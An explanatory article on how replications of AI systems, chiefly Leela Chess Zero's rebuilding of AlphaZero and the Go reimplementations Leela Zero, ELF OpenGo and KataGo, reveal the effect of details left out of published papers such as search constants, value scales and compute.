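# What Replications Reveal About Undisclosed Details in AI Systems

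## What replications can show about undisclosed details

AI companies often announce a new system with a paper that explains the general method but omits some of what another team would need to build it, such as settings, training data, code, and failed experiments. A replication is an independent attempt to rebuild a published system and match its performance without the original code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Researchers and volunteers have tried to replicate programs that play chess and Go, the language model GPT-3, CLIP (which matches images with text), methods for training chatbots from human feedback, and models that reason at length before they answer. How close they came and how long they took are evidence about how much the original systems depended on undisclosed details.

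The missing piece can be a single number. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, posted a preprint about AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero did not lose once to the champion chess engine Stockfish. They gave the learning rates, the number of training games and the number of chips. They did not give the value of one constant in the search, usually written $c_{puct}$. As Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains, the program explores whichever move has the highest value of

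$$Q + c_{puct} \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{total}}}{1+N}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average evaluation so far, $P$ is the neural network's first guess at how good it is, $N$ counts the visits to the move and $N_{total}$ the visits to the position before it. A large constant sends the search towards moves it has hardly tried, and a small one keeps it on moves that already look good. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project to rebuild AlphaZero for chess, spent months guessing. Its developers judged one early setting too low, and the next, 5.0, never really worked. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) they called the constant "one of the crucial details missing", and by then DeepMind had finally published it.

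The difference between the two programs doesn't show how much playing strength the replication lost because of that one gap, and the reasons apply to every other replication too.

### Replication and its neighbours

In AI policy research, "diffusion" means the spread of AI models, methods, data and know-how from their developers to other actors. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, describes four main mechanisms. In open publication, developers release their work or let others release it. In replication, someone trains a model with the same architecture as the original, starting from random weights, and gets within 2% of the original's performance on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, someone makes a relatively small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better. In multiple discovery,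 two actors reach the same result independently.

Cottier's test for a replication is strict. He says the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and requiring an identical architecture assumes that the developers published theirs, which they may not have done. His test also counts only successes. The looser definition counts any independent attempt to rebuild the system and match it, including failed attempts, which can reveal as much about the missing details as successful ones.

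In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers with shared code and data (86%) and five of the fifteen with only shared data (33%). The sample is small, but the direction is no surprise, because whoever runs the original code inherits every choice in it, including the ones nobody wrote down. A successful rerun confirms the result but doesn't show which of those choices mattered.

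In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%), and more than once his version did better than the original. So a capable reader can often reproduce a result from an incomplete paper, at least for research on that scale, which is far below that of GPT-3.

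Two other routes to a similar model give weaker evidence about hidden details. A team that matches the original by a somewhat different method, which Cottier calls incremental research, may have recovered the original recipe (the full set of choices that turns data and compute into a trained model) or found an alternative, and the benchmark score doesn't show which. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives weaker evidence still. The new model learns its answers from the original, so its makers don't have to work out how the original learned to produce them.

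### Six kinds of withheld detail

What developers keep back falls roughly into six kinds, and outsiders pay a different price to recover each.

- Hyperparameters are settings that the developers choose and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate or AlphaZero's search constant. Outsiders can search for good values if each trial is cheap enough. Raff found a strong association between a paper's stating its hyperparameters and his own success with it.
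- Code-level choices are decisions so small that they rarely reach the paper. The AlphaZero preprint scores a loss as −1 and a win as +1, and Leela's developers ran their search on that scale. A year later Matthew Lai of DeepMind explained, in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), that the search itself used a scale from 0 to 1. The change halves the spread of $Q$, so a given $c_{puct}$ weighs twice as heavily on DeepMind's scale as on Leela's. Had DeepMind published the constant without the scale, it would have misled them.
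- Data covers what went into training and how the developers filtered, altered and divided it. In the papers that Gundersen and colleagues tried, a mismatch between the dataset named and the version available online was the strongest predictor of failure. Poor documentation of the code hardly mattered, so long as there was code.
- Compute and infrastructure means the chips and the engineering that keeps them working together. Developers may disclose the quantity, but that puts nothing in anyone else's hands. DeepMind stated openly that it had used 5,000 of its own specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's training games.
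- Negative results are the experiments that did not work. They can cost more than the one that did: Cottier estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and for the whole project, trial and error included, $49 million.
- Evaluation settings are the conditions of the test, such as the opponent, the thinking time, the wording of the prompt and the number of attempts allowed.

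For all of these, outsiders already know from the announcement that the method works, which rules out the dead end that would waste the most effort. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) studied the Leela project in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* and thought rebuilding AlphaZero was difficult, but not nearly as difficult as inventing it.

Some missing details do not fit the list, because practitioners also have tacit knowledge, meaning skills that they do not or cannot write down. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that Raff reproduced 85% of results when authors helped him and 4% when they did not answer his emails. It sensibly cautions that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help.

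### Why a raw gap is not a measurement

When a replication falls short of the original system, it is usually too soon to conclude that undisclosed details explain the difference.

Parity means performance equal to the original system's on a stated test, within a stated margin such as Cottier's 2%, and both the test and the margin have to be chosen first. For games, the usual unit is Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. By the conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score 0.76 per game. Silver and colleagues printed the Elo formula with the natural exponential instead of the standard power of ten, which, taken literally, would give an expected score of only 0.62 for the same difference.

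Test conditions can reverse a result. In May 2018 Albert Silver (2018), a Leela volunteer (not DeepMind's David Silver), reported in *cPUCT=3.0 is +66 Elo* that raising the search constant from 1.7 to 3.0 improved his program's score against another engine from 50.5 to 60 out of 100. Another forum member replied that over so few games this "could just be luck". Silver then played the two settings against each other for 254 games, and the higher value was 40 Elo ahead. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela Zero, ran what he took to be the equivalent comparison in another version of the software, with much less thinking time. The lower value won 82 games, drew 12 and lost 6, a lead of more than 300 Elo on FIDE's table. He suspected the time control or the software but could not say which.

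A language model's final loss (its error in predicting text) varies between training runs even when the settings are identical. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) puts this variation at about 0.1%, so smaller differences between runs can't be distinguished from noise.

Replications also contain their own mistakes. Leela's developers described one of their training runs as "test10 without the bugs", test10 being an earlier run. Bugs weaken a system just as missing details do, and nobody can tell the two apart from the final score alone.

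The largest confounder is compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Researchers deal with it by turning a difference in performance into a difference in cost. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better recipe cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{compute the baseline needs}}{\text{compute the better recipe needs}}$$

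with both measured at the same performance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives an example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*: a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that the leading companies regularly find multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes 2 and once in a while 10.

To calculate a multiplier, researchers need the baseline's performance at several levels of compute, so that they can estimate how much compute it would have needed to match the better recipe. Those levels must be close together, because, as *LeRoPE* (2026) warns, straight-line interpolation between training runs a factor of ten or more apart overstates the multiplier. Comparing only two finished models can give absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month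 after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a month of progress in methods would imply a yearly improvement factor of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million.

The multiplier is a common unit for the value of a better optimizer, better training data, or a more skilled researcher. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, scores a researcher by dividing the compute that an expert needs to reach a given result by the compute that the researcher needs. On this definition, doubling a researcher's skill has the same effect as doubling the hardware available for experiments. A replication by a less practised team will therefore show a gap that looks just like a secret multiplier in the original.

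### What a clean comparison needs

A replication can isolate the effect of undisclosed details only if everything else is the same, including the starting model. This is easy for a program like AlphaZero, because the original and the copy both begin with random weights. But human feedback and reasoning training begin from an already trained language model, and a better base model can account for the whole gap between the original and the copy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Amodei argued that several companies could produce such models if they had a strong base model.

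The two should also use similar compute, counting trial runs as well as the final one, and be evaluated on the same test with the same settings.

The remaining requirement is ablations, which add or remove one component while keeping the rest fixed to measure what that component contributes. If a team changes five things at once and matches the original system's performance, it learns that the five together were enough, but not which of them the original developers relied on.

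In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) varied the components of small language models one at a time and measured a compute multiplier for each. The product of the individual multipliers was 21.7, but combining the improvements in one model gave a multiplier of 7.9. Ablating each missing detail separately and multiplying the results will thus tend to overstate what the details were worth together.

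But some details may matter more at larger scale. The same team compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold at an easy level of loss to 29-fold at a harder one. Most of the smaller changes the team tested showed no such growth, and its models had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. Still, a replicator who can run only small experiments may honestly report that a hidden detail hardly matters when it matters a great deal at the original's size.

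A replication that matches the original's scores does not show whether the withheld detail mattered. The team may have done without it, or may have rediscovered it after months of search. In the second case, knowing the detail would have saved the team time and compute.

Outsiders can rarely meet all these conditions, because they often lack the base model and the compute. The nearest substitute is for the original developers to publish the missing detail later, so that people who already have a working copy can add it and measure the change. Leela's developers had that chance in December 2018, when DeepMind released the fuller version of its paper. But they were impatient and changed several settings in the middle of a training run, which by their own account gave results "that might be hard to interpret".

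## Chess: Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind published AlphaZero's method in two papers, a year apart, and Leela's volunteers spent most of that year rebuilding the program from the first paper alone. Chess therefore comes closer than the other cases to a natural experiment, in which outside events rather than researchers create the before and after. The December 2017 preprint omitted the search constant, the rule for when self-play stops choosing moves at random, and the value the search gives to untried moves. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) supplied all three, along with pseudocode.

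### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a chess position and the seven positions before it as a stack of 8×8 grids. It outputs a probability for each possible move, written as the vector $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$ that estimates the result of the game. Silver and colleagues started from random weights and repeated four steps.

1. The program searches. It runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows the highest-scoring move at every turn until it reaches a position that the network has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the average for every move along the path, reversing it at alternate turns because what is good for one player is bad for the other.
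2. The program plays a move. It goes by how many simulations went through each move, and either picks at random in proportion to those counts or takes the largest.
3. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the final result $z$ (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win) and with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of simulations that each move received.
4. A training process draws positions from recent games and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

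$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls $v$ towards the game's actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The next games use the updated network immediately. This improves play because a search of 800 simulations corrects some of the network's initial predictions. The network learns to imitate the corrected version, so the next search starts from better predictions. For chess, DeepMind generated 44 million games in nine hours and trained the network on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions.

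At each turn of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest $Q + c_{puct} \cdot P \cdot \sqrt{N_{total}}/(1+N)$, which adds an exploration term to the move's average evaluation $Q$. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability $P$ of 0.4 and $N = 59$ visits, so its exploration term is $c_{puct}$ times $0.4 \times 10/60$, or 0.067. Move B has a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits, so its term is $c_{puct}$ times 0.2. The search therefore tries B next if $0.133 \times c_{puct}$ is larger than A's lead in $Q$. B can be 0.13 worse than A and still get the next visit if $c_{puct}$ is 1, or 0.67 worse if it is 5.

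### What the preprint left out

Silver and colleagues described this formula in words in the preprint but did not print it. They referred readers to the paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, for every parameter they did not specify, but that paper did not give the constant either, as Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018) noted. They wrote one sentence on how the program picks its moves in training, saying that it does so "in proportion to the root visit count", and the volunteers took that to cover the whole game. Silver and colleagues also listed three cuts in the learning rate without saying when to make them, and gave no starting value for an untried move.

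According to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018), the paper spent nearly a year in peer review, and within a day of its release Matthew Lai of DeepMind was answering questions about it on a chess forum. The delay therefore doesn't look like an attempt to hold anyone back, although DeepMind did not release the code or the trained network.

### Fourteen uses of every position

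Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started Leela Chess Zero by adapting Leela Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Go program, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Volunteers' computers play the games and upload them to a server, which trains new networks on them and sends the networks back to the volunteers. Albert Silver's *Leela Chess Zero* reported in April 2018 that the engine was rated around 2700 on good hardware after about two months.

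Soon afterwards, from network 253 onwards, the ratings began to swing and then to fall. The developers worked out why in Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018). Volunteers were playing about 160,000 games a day, with about 135 positions in each, so the project generated 21.6 million positions a day. The server was training about six networks a day on 51.2 million positions each, which comes to 307.2 million. Dividing one by the other,

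$$\frac{307.2 \text{ million}}{21.6 \text{ million}} \approx 14.2$$

so the server was using each position about 14 times, when the developers thought the ideal was once or slightly less.

Every position in a game is labelled with the same final result, so a network trained repeatedly on the same game can memorise who won instead of learning to judge the position. As a stopgap, the developers cut the weight of the $(z-v)^2$ term in the loss to 0.25, and the self-play rating immediately started to rise.

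DeepMind had published the numbers needed to find the problem, so an incomplete preprint does not fully explain it. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.87 billion positions in total, which is about 65 for each of its 44 million games. Leela's server was using 1,920 per game. If AlphaZero's games were about as long as Leela's, DeepMind sampled each position about 0.5 times on average.

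The volunteers had too few games. To use each game only once, they needed either 14 times as many players or a new network every two and a half days instead of every four hours. They decided to wait for 100,000 to 500,000 new games before each new network.

### Borrowing a constant from AlphaGo

The volunteers were also guessing at $c_{puct}$. In the spring they lowered it from 0.85 to 0.6, and a volunteer's test soon afterwards suggested raising it instead. During the oversampling trouble, a developer who posts as Error323 argued for copying every DeepMind setting they could find, because "none of us has the amount of compute" to look for better ones scientifically.

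The developers followed that advice as far as they could when they began a new training run, test20, on 30 August 2018. They set the constant to 5, the value DeepMind had used in the original AlphaGo, and expected this to improve tactics and vary the openings. They also adopted larger batches and a technique called ghost batch normalisation because both were closer to what DeepMind had done. The developer who announced the run admitted that he didn't really know what ghost batch normalisation was.

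At the start of test20, one error measure jumped when it should have dropped, and the developers spent more than a day adjusting parameters before they could start self-play. They had expected the run to overtake its predecessor, test10, in six or seven weeks. After 11 weeks it had not, and they suspended it.

That left test30, which the developers had started in September for other reasons. Leela Chess Zero's *TB Rescoring* (2018) explains that they wanted to try a different way of initialising the network and to correct the results of training games with endgame tablebases, which are precomputed tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Test30 also ran with a constant of 5. A constant that high spreads the visits over many moves, so the network learns flatter probabilities. To counter this, they added "policy sharpening", which exaggerates the differences between the visit shares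 before the network trains on them.

By December, Leela Chess Zero's strongest network for actual play was still number 11248, from test10. The project had gone almost six months without a better one, and volunteers were leaving, which reduced the supply of games for training the next network.

### A constant without its scale

In the 2018 paper, DeepMind replaced the constant with a quantity that grows slowly with the number of visits:

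$$C = \ln\frac{1 + N_{total} + 19652}{19652} + 1.25$$

AlphaZero's exploration rate never rises above 1.29 in an 800-simulation training search, so the value that mattered for training was 1.25. In a long match search of a million visits, the rate reaches 5.2. Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) notes that DeepMind gave no supporting experiments for the formula's two constants and never discussed why it had changed the formula. Outsiders could copy the constants but could not tell how carefully DeepMind had chosen them.

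The constant 1.25 is also useless without the scale for move values, which runs from 0 to 1 in DeepMind's search and from −1 to 1 in Leela's. In the earlier position with 100 visits, if move A averages 0.60 and move B 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale, A leads by 0.15. B's advantage in the exploration term is $0.133 \times 1.25 = 0.167$, so DeepMind's search tries B. On the −1-to-1 scale, the same averages are 0.20 and −0.10. A now leads by 0.30, so the search tries A if the constant stays the same. Doubling the constant to 2.5 restores DeepMind's choice for any pair of moves.

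DeepMind's preprint had pointed readers to the wrong scale. In *Alphazero news*, the forum thread where Lai answered questions, Pascutto recalled that he had first assumed a range from 0 to 1, as older papers did. Other people pointed out that the AlphaZero papers used −1 to 1, so the developers changed it, and it now turned out that the original had been right. The early Leela figures probably mix the scales as well, since the rewritten program's default of 1.7 is exactly double the old program's 0.85. With every value on the −1-to-1 scale, the guesses look like this:

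| Setting | Value as stated | On the −1 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Early Leela program | 0.85 | probably 1.7 |
| The same program after the spring 2018 change | 0.6 | probably 1.2 |
| Test20, and test30 until December 2018 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| AlphaZero, in training | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Leela's default after the paper (version 0.19.1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The volunteers had tried values for this constant well below and well above DeepMind's. Their December summary gives AlphaZero's value as 2.4, which is slightly wrong.

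### Is an untried move a loss or a draw?

Leela's documentation is inconsistent about the value AlphaZero gives to a move the search has not visited. In their December summary, the developers described DeepMind's rule as "assume any move you haven't evaluated as losing". But the project's *Alphazero Primer* gives the value as 0, meaning a draw.

The December summary is right. In erenon's copy, *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (2018), an unvisited move has a value of 0. When the program passes an evaluation from one player to the other, it subtracts the value from 1, which makes sense only if a loss is 0 and a win is 1. A comment in the code gives an untrained network's evaluation as 0.5, which would be a draw on that scale. Lai also confirmed on the forum that all values start as losses. The primer's mistake probably comes from reading DeepMind's 0 on Leela's scale, where 0 is a draw.

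Whether untried moves count as losses or draws can change which move the search visits next. In the example position, on DeepMind's scale and with its constant, move A scores 0.68 and move B 0.70. An untried move to which the network gives a probability of only 2% would have an exploration term of $1.25 \times 0.02 \times 10$, or 0.25. If untried moves count as losses, its score is 0.25 and the search ignores it. If they count as draws, its score is 0.75 and it gets the next visit, ahead of A and B.

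### The temperature rule and Leela's endgames

The temperature rule is the missing detail most clearly linked to a particular weakness. Temperature controls how randomly the program picks its moves in self-play. In the pseudocode, AlphaZero picks at random for the first 30 half-moves, 15 by each player, and then always plays the most visited move. Leela had been picking at random throughout the game.

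Pascutto explained in the same forum thread that if both sides sometimes blunder on purpose, a blunder in a drawn endgame will eventually let the side with the advantage win. The training data therefore contained many drawn endgames labelled as wins, and Leela learned to rate such endgames as winnable. The developers blamed its poor endgame play mainly on their temperature settings. They were slow to act on this in their existing run, test30. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in January* (2019) reported only in late January 2019 that they had turned off the randomness in that run's endgames. The tablebase corrections, which they had designed before anyone knew the cause, treated the same symptom by giving the mislabelled games their true result.

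In the pseudocode, the function that randomly chooses a move is an empty placeholder. When the Leela developer who posts as crem asked about it in *Alphazero news*, Lai answered that training used "softmax sampling" on the visit counts with a temperature of 1. Taken literally, that makes a move with 300 visits about 22,000 times as likely as one with 290. In both papers, however, DeepMind describes sampling in proportion to visits, which makes the two moves almost equally likely.

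The developer of AlphaZero.jl, another reimplementation, had a similar problem with the AlphaGo Zero paper. *Announcing AlphaZero.jl* calls the paper misleading because it uses one symbol both for the probabilities with which the program picks its moves and for the network's training target. Leela's developers cleared up the confusion for him.

### What changed after December 2018

The developers experimented with DeepMind's settings until about 17 December and concluded that AlphaZero's parameters were good and policy sharpening was bad. On 19 December they cut test30's learning rate for the second time, and the networks immediately got stronger. Because the cut came so soon after the experiments, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from that of DeepMind's settings. Leela's networks often got stronger after such cuts, which DeepMind had mentioned in the preprint,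 and the developers would have made this one sooner if they had not been experimenting.

The Leela Chess Zero developers had a better chance to measure the effect of the newly published AlphaZero details in test40, which started on 8 January 2019 and used some of those details from the beginning. But test40 also included a new type of network layer and the tablebase corrections, so even this run did not isolate the effect of the details.

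DeepMind's constants may not have been the best for Leela in match play. In *Understanding CPuct settings in Lc0 v0.19.1*, Jupiter (2018) discussed the settings with other volunteers. One had always found a CPuct of 2.5 best at 800 visits a move, the number used in AlphaZero's training searches, while Jupiter had found that 3.2 did better in games played on a clock. Jupiter then tried a version of the formula that grew more slowly than Leela's new default. It scored 54 out of 100 against the default, a lead of about 28 Elo with a standard deviation of 15.5, so the gain may be luck.

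### The championships

Leela's results in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) show how far it could get without the missing details. For Season 14, which started in November 2018, Leela's developers entered network 11248. They had trained it with a faulty constant, random moves in the endgame and several known bugs. *TCEC14* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) records that Leela won the third, second and first divisions, scoring between 70% and 80% in each.

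For the premier division, the Leela developers switched to a network from test30, which finished second to Stockfish. In the 100-game final in February 2019, a newer test30 network lost to Stockfish 50.5–49.5, with 10 wins for Stockfish, 9 for Leela and 81 draws, according to Chessdom. *TCEC15* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) reports that a test40 network won the season 15 final 53.5–46.5 in May. That was about 17 months after the AlphaZero preprint, and against a much newer Stockfish than the one AlphaZero had beaten.

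It is harder to say whether Leela had caught up with AlphaZero itself, because nobody outside DeepMind could play against AlphaZero. The two can only be compared through a common opponent, Stockfish 8. AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100 against it in the 2017 match, a lead of about 100 Elo. In the 2018 paper, with three hours per game and different hardware, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of only about 50 Elo. During TCEC season 14 the organisers staged an imitation of the match, in which Leela won 24 games, lost 5 and drew 71, a lead of nearly 70 Elo. But they gave Stockfish 12 threads, compared with 64 in the 2017 match and 44 cores in the 2018 one. AlphaZero's two results differ from each other by more than Leela's differs from either, so the three matches can't rank the programs.

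Kai Laskos, a regular on the forum, tried to adjust for hardware. In December 2018 he estimated that Leela needed about two and a half times AlphaZero's search speed, relative to Stockfish's, to get similar results, and he thought Leela was still well behind. Another member thought Leela and AlphaZero were about equal.

### Details, bugs and compute

Some of Leela's lost strength came from a bug unrelated to DeepMind. For months, the program that played the games ignored the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move (a player can claim a draw at 50), although the developers included this input in training. After they fixed the bug in version 0.10, the rating jumped briefly and then continued to fall. They concluded that overfitting from oversampling was a bigger cause of the decline. A related problem may stem partly from the preprint. The developers entered the same count as a raw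 number up to 99, while every other input was 0 or 1. DeepMind had described the count only as a real number, without giving a scale.

A second bug was in the cache, which stores the network's evaluations for reuse. The network's output depends on the previous positions as well as the current one, but the cache could return an evaluation from a game that had reached the same position by a different route. The developers fixed this, along with a small error in counting repetitions, at the start of test20. Since they changed the constant to 5 at the same time, nobody can say how much strength the fixes added.

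Leela's largest handicap was compute. At 160,000 games a day, its volunteers would have needed 275 days to play as many training games as AlphaZero played in nine hours. The gap narrowed quickly. In January 2019, the top five contributors alone played 25 million games, more than half of AlphaZero's total, and one of them played nearly 14 million. The hardware gap was always smaller in match play, because DeepMind estimated that each of the four chips AlphaZero used in matches was about as fast as a high-end graphics card.

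The shortage of compute also increased the time lost to the missing details. DeepMind could have tried a constant of 5 and seen the result the same day, because its whole training run took nine hours. The volunteers ran test20 for 11 weeks before giving up on it. The withheld details seem to have delayed Leela by several months and considerably weakened its endgame play. A network that lacked them still won three divisions, which suggests that most of AlphaZero's strength came from the method DeepMind had published, given enough games.

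### How far Leela has moved from the recipe

Leela's later strength is weak evidence of how much DeepMind's undisclosed details mattered, because Leela's developers have since replaced much of the method. AlphaZero used no chess knowledge beyond the rules, so the tablebase corrections were already a departure. Leela's network now predicts how many moves remain and estimates separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, whereas AlphaZero's network estimated a single number. The search initially gives an untried move the value of the position before it, minus a deduction, instead of counting it as a loss.

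The biggest change came in 2022, when the developers replaced the convolutional network, a design from image recognition, with a transformer. Training also follows AlphaZero's method less closely. AlphaZero's network always trained on games that its own latest versions had just played, whereas Kolby Mcgowan, on the same chess forum, described a recent large Leela network, BT5, as "saturated" on games from an older run called T80. Leela keeps two parts of the 2017 design, the idea of learning from self-play and the search formula with its exploration constant.

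## Go: Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Leela's chess volunteers were missing some of DeepMind's settings and had less hardware, so it is hard to tell how much each shortage hurt their results. Go, in which two players place stones on a 19×19 board to surround territory, allows a better comparison because three teams rebuilt the same method with very different amounts of computing power. Gian-Carlo Pascutto ran Leela Zero on volunteers' home computers. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs). David Wu trained KataGo on fewer than 30, after changing the method so that it needed less computation.

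### Leela Zero and the 1,700 years

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Within days Pascutto had rebuilt its neural network and timed it on a high-end consumer GPU, as Pascutto (2017) described in *Zero performance*, a post to a computer Go mailing list. DeepMind's program took 0.4 seconds over each self-play move, which meant 1,600 simulations. His card needed 9.3 seconds. DeepMind had generated 29 million games, and he assumed about 200 moves in each:

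$$9.3 \text{ s} \times 200 \times 29 \text{ million} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{10} \text{ s} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ years}$$

He hoped ten volunteers might join him, or 80 with a lot of luck, but the work would still take 20 to 170 years.

Pascutto's first estimate had been seven years, because DeepMind's paper mentioned 64 GPUs. Those GPUs only trained the network, and DeepMind had not said how many machines played the games. Another subscriber pointed him to a report that DeepMind had used thousands of its own specialised chips. Because the amount of compute was undisclosed, his first estimate had been too low by a factor of more than 200.

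Members of the mailing list then worked out how to start smaller. A network with half as many layers and half as many channels per layer would need about one-eighth of the computation, and searching 400 simulations per move would cut it by another factor of four. Pascutto added that nothing would be wasted, since the volunteers could later train a bigger network on the small network's games. He also remembered that DeepMind's first Go paper had omitted the value that the search gives to an untried move, the same omission that later caused problems for the chess project.

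He released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017. Its documentation describes it as a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero, but it corrects a flaw in the original. DeepMind's network received a grid that was all ones when Black was to move and all zeros when White was. Because such networks pad the edges of the board, this made the edge slightly easier for the network to detect when it played Black than when it played White. Leela Zero uses a grid for each colour, which removes the imbalance.

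By early May 2018 the volunteers had played about 7 million games, according to Uberdude in the Go forum thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. Leela Zero's network 130 came after about that many games, and Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, judged that on good hardware it was at least as strong as a strong professional. The volunteers therefore needed about six months to reach that level. They needed more than a year to reach the top level, Wu wrote in a blog post for Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked.

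Leela Zero's developers told Wu that from around network 132 the project also trained on games generated by Facebook's much larger and stronger network. This is close to distillation, so Leela Zero's later strength doesn't show what volunteers could have achieved with only DeepMind's papers and their own games.

### ELF OpenGo: the same gaps with 2,000 GPUs

Facebook's researchers began early in 2018 and released ELF OpenGo and its weights in May. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, first reported a 200–0 record against Leela Zero. The next day they corrected it to 198–2, after finding that their set-up had given Leela Zero less thinking time than intended. According to forum members, training used 2,000 GPUs for two weeks.

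ELF also won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. It ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds per move, while the professionals had unlimited time. But Facebook's researchers had changed the code during training, so nobody, including them, could reproduce the network that won those games. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) call that network the prototype in *ELF OpenGo* and decline to describe it in detail.

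They then trained a new model from scratch with fixed code. It generated 20 million games over about 16 days and was superhuman after nine. No professional played it. The evidence for its strength is its 60% win rate against the prototype by the end of training, which Facebook (2019) also reported. Nobody could test either model against AlphaZero, and Tian and colleagues claim only that theirs is "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size.

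They list what they could not find in DeepMind's papers:

- The exploration constant $c_{puct}$. They kept a fixed value instead of DeepMind's 2018 formula, and chose 1.5.
- The virtual loss. When several threads search in parallel, the program temporarily counts a loss against any move that one thread is exploring, so that the others look elsewhere. They set the size of this loss to 1.
- The number of recent games from which AlphaZero drew its training positions. They used AlphaGo Zero's figure of 500,000.
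- Whether the network learns to copy the search's visit shares throughout the game, or only its single favourite move after the first 30 moves. They used the shares throughout.

The ELF OpenGo team tested exploration constants of 0.5, 1.5 and 5.0 in training runs a third as long as the main one. The run with 1.5 was clearly the best. The values are too far apart to show whether DeepMind's would have been better, but the test ruled out 5.0, which the Leela Chess Zero volunteers used for 11 weeks of test20.

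The virtual loss mattered too. In games against a copy of the prototype with the default virtual loss of 1, a copy set to 0.5 won 49%. A copy set to 2 won only 32%, about 130 Elo worse than the default, and a copy set to 0.1 won 22%, about 220 Elo worse. These tests changed the setting only during play, so they don't show how much a bad value would have hurt a whole training run.

The largest difference came from a choice that DeepMind had published. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the old one before using it for self-play, and AlphaZero dropped the test. Facebook's researchers trained two small networks for 12 hours, one by each procedure, and the one trained AlphaZero's way beat the other 100–0. Removing the waiting between stages increased the rate of self-play more than fivefold on their hardware.

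ELF generated about 13 games for every training batch of 2,048 positions, and training suffered when that ratio fell well below ten. If a game lasts about 200 moves, ten games per batch means training uses each position about once. Leela's chess developers had settled on the same rate after oversampling caused them similar trouble.

Another problem was how the code rescaled signals between the network's layers. It used running averages, which in most standard software lag behind the network as it changes. Every 1,000 training batches, Facebook's researchers recalculated the averages from 50 fresh batches, which made the network noticeably stronger and more consistent.

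Facebook faced much the same gaps in DeepMind's papers as the volunteers did, but got past them in months because it had the resources to test its guesses. Its program still never fully learned ladders, long forced sequences of captures that human beginners pick up after a few examples. DeepMind had also reported that its own program learned them late.

### What KataGo changed

Wu wanted to reduce the computation the method needed, and he published two rounds of results. In February 2019 he trained KataGo for a week, using 16 to 32 GPUs for self-play, and it ended just below the strength of Leela Zero's network 130. KataGo won 226 games (45%) of a 500-game match against that network. This is a deficit of about 33 Elo, only slightly more than two standard deviations of sampling error.

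To compare costs, Wu counted how many times each program had consulted its network during self-play and converted the counts to a common network size. At three levels of strength, the estimates were:

| Strength on good hardware | Leela Zero (millions) | KataGo (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong club player | 46,000 | 562 | 82 |
| Top amateur | 85,000 | 2,466 | 34 |
| Strong professional | 157,000 | 30,000 | 5 |

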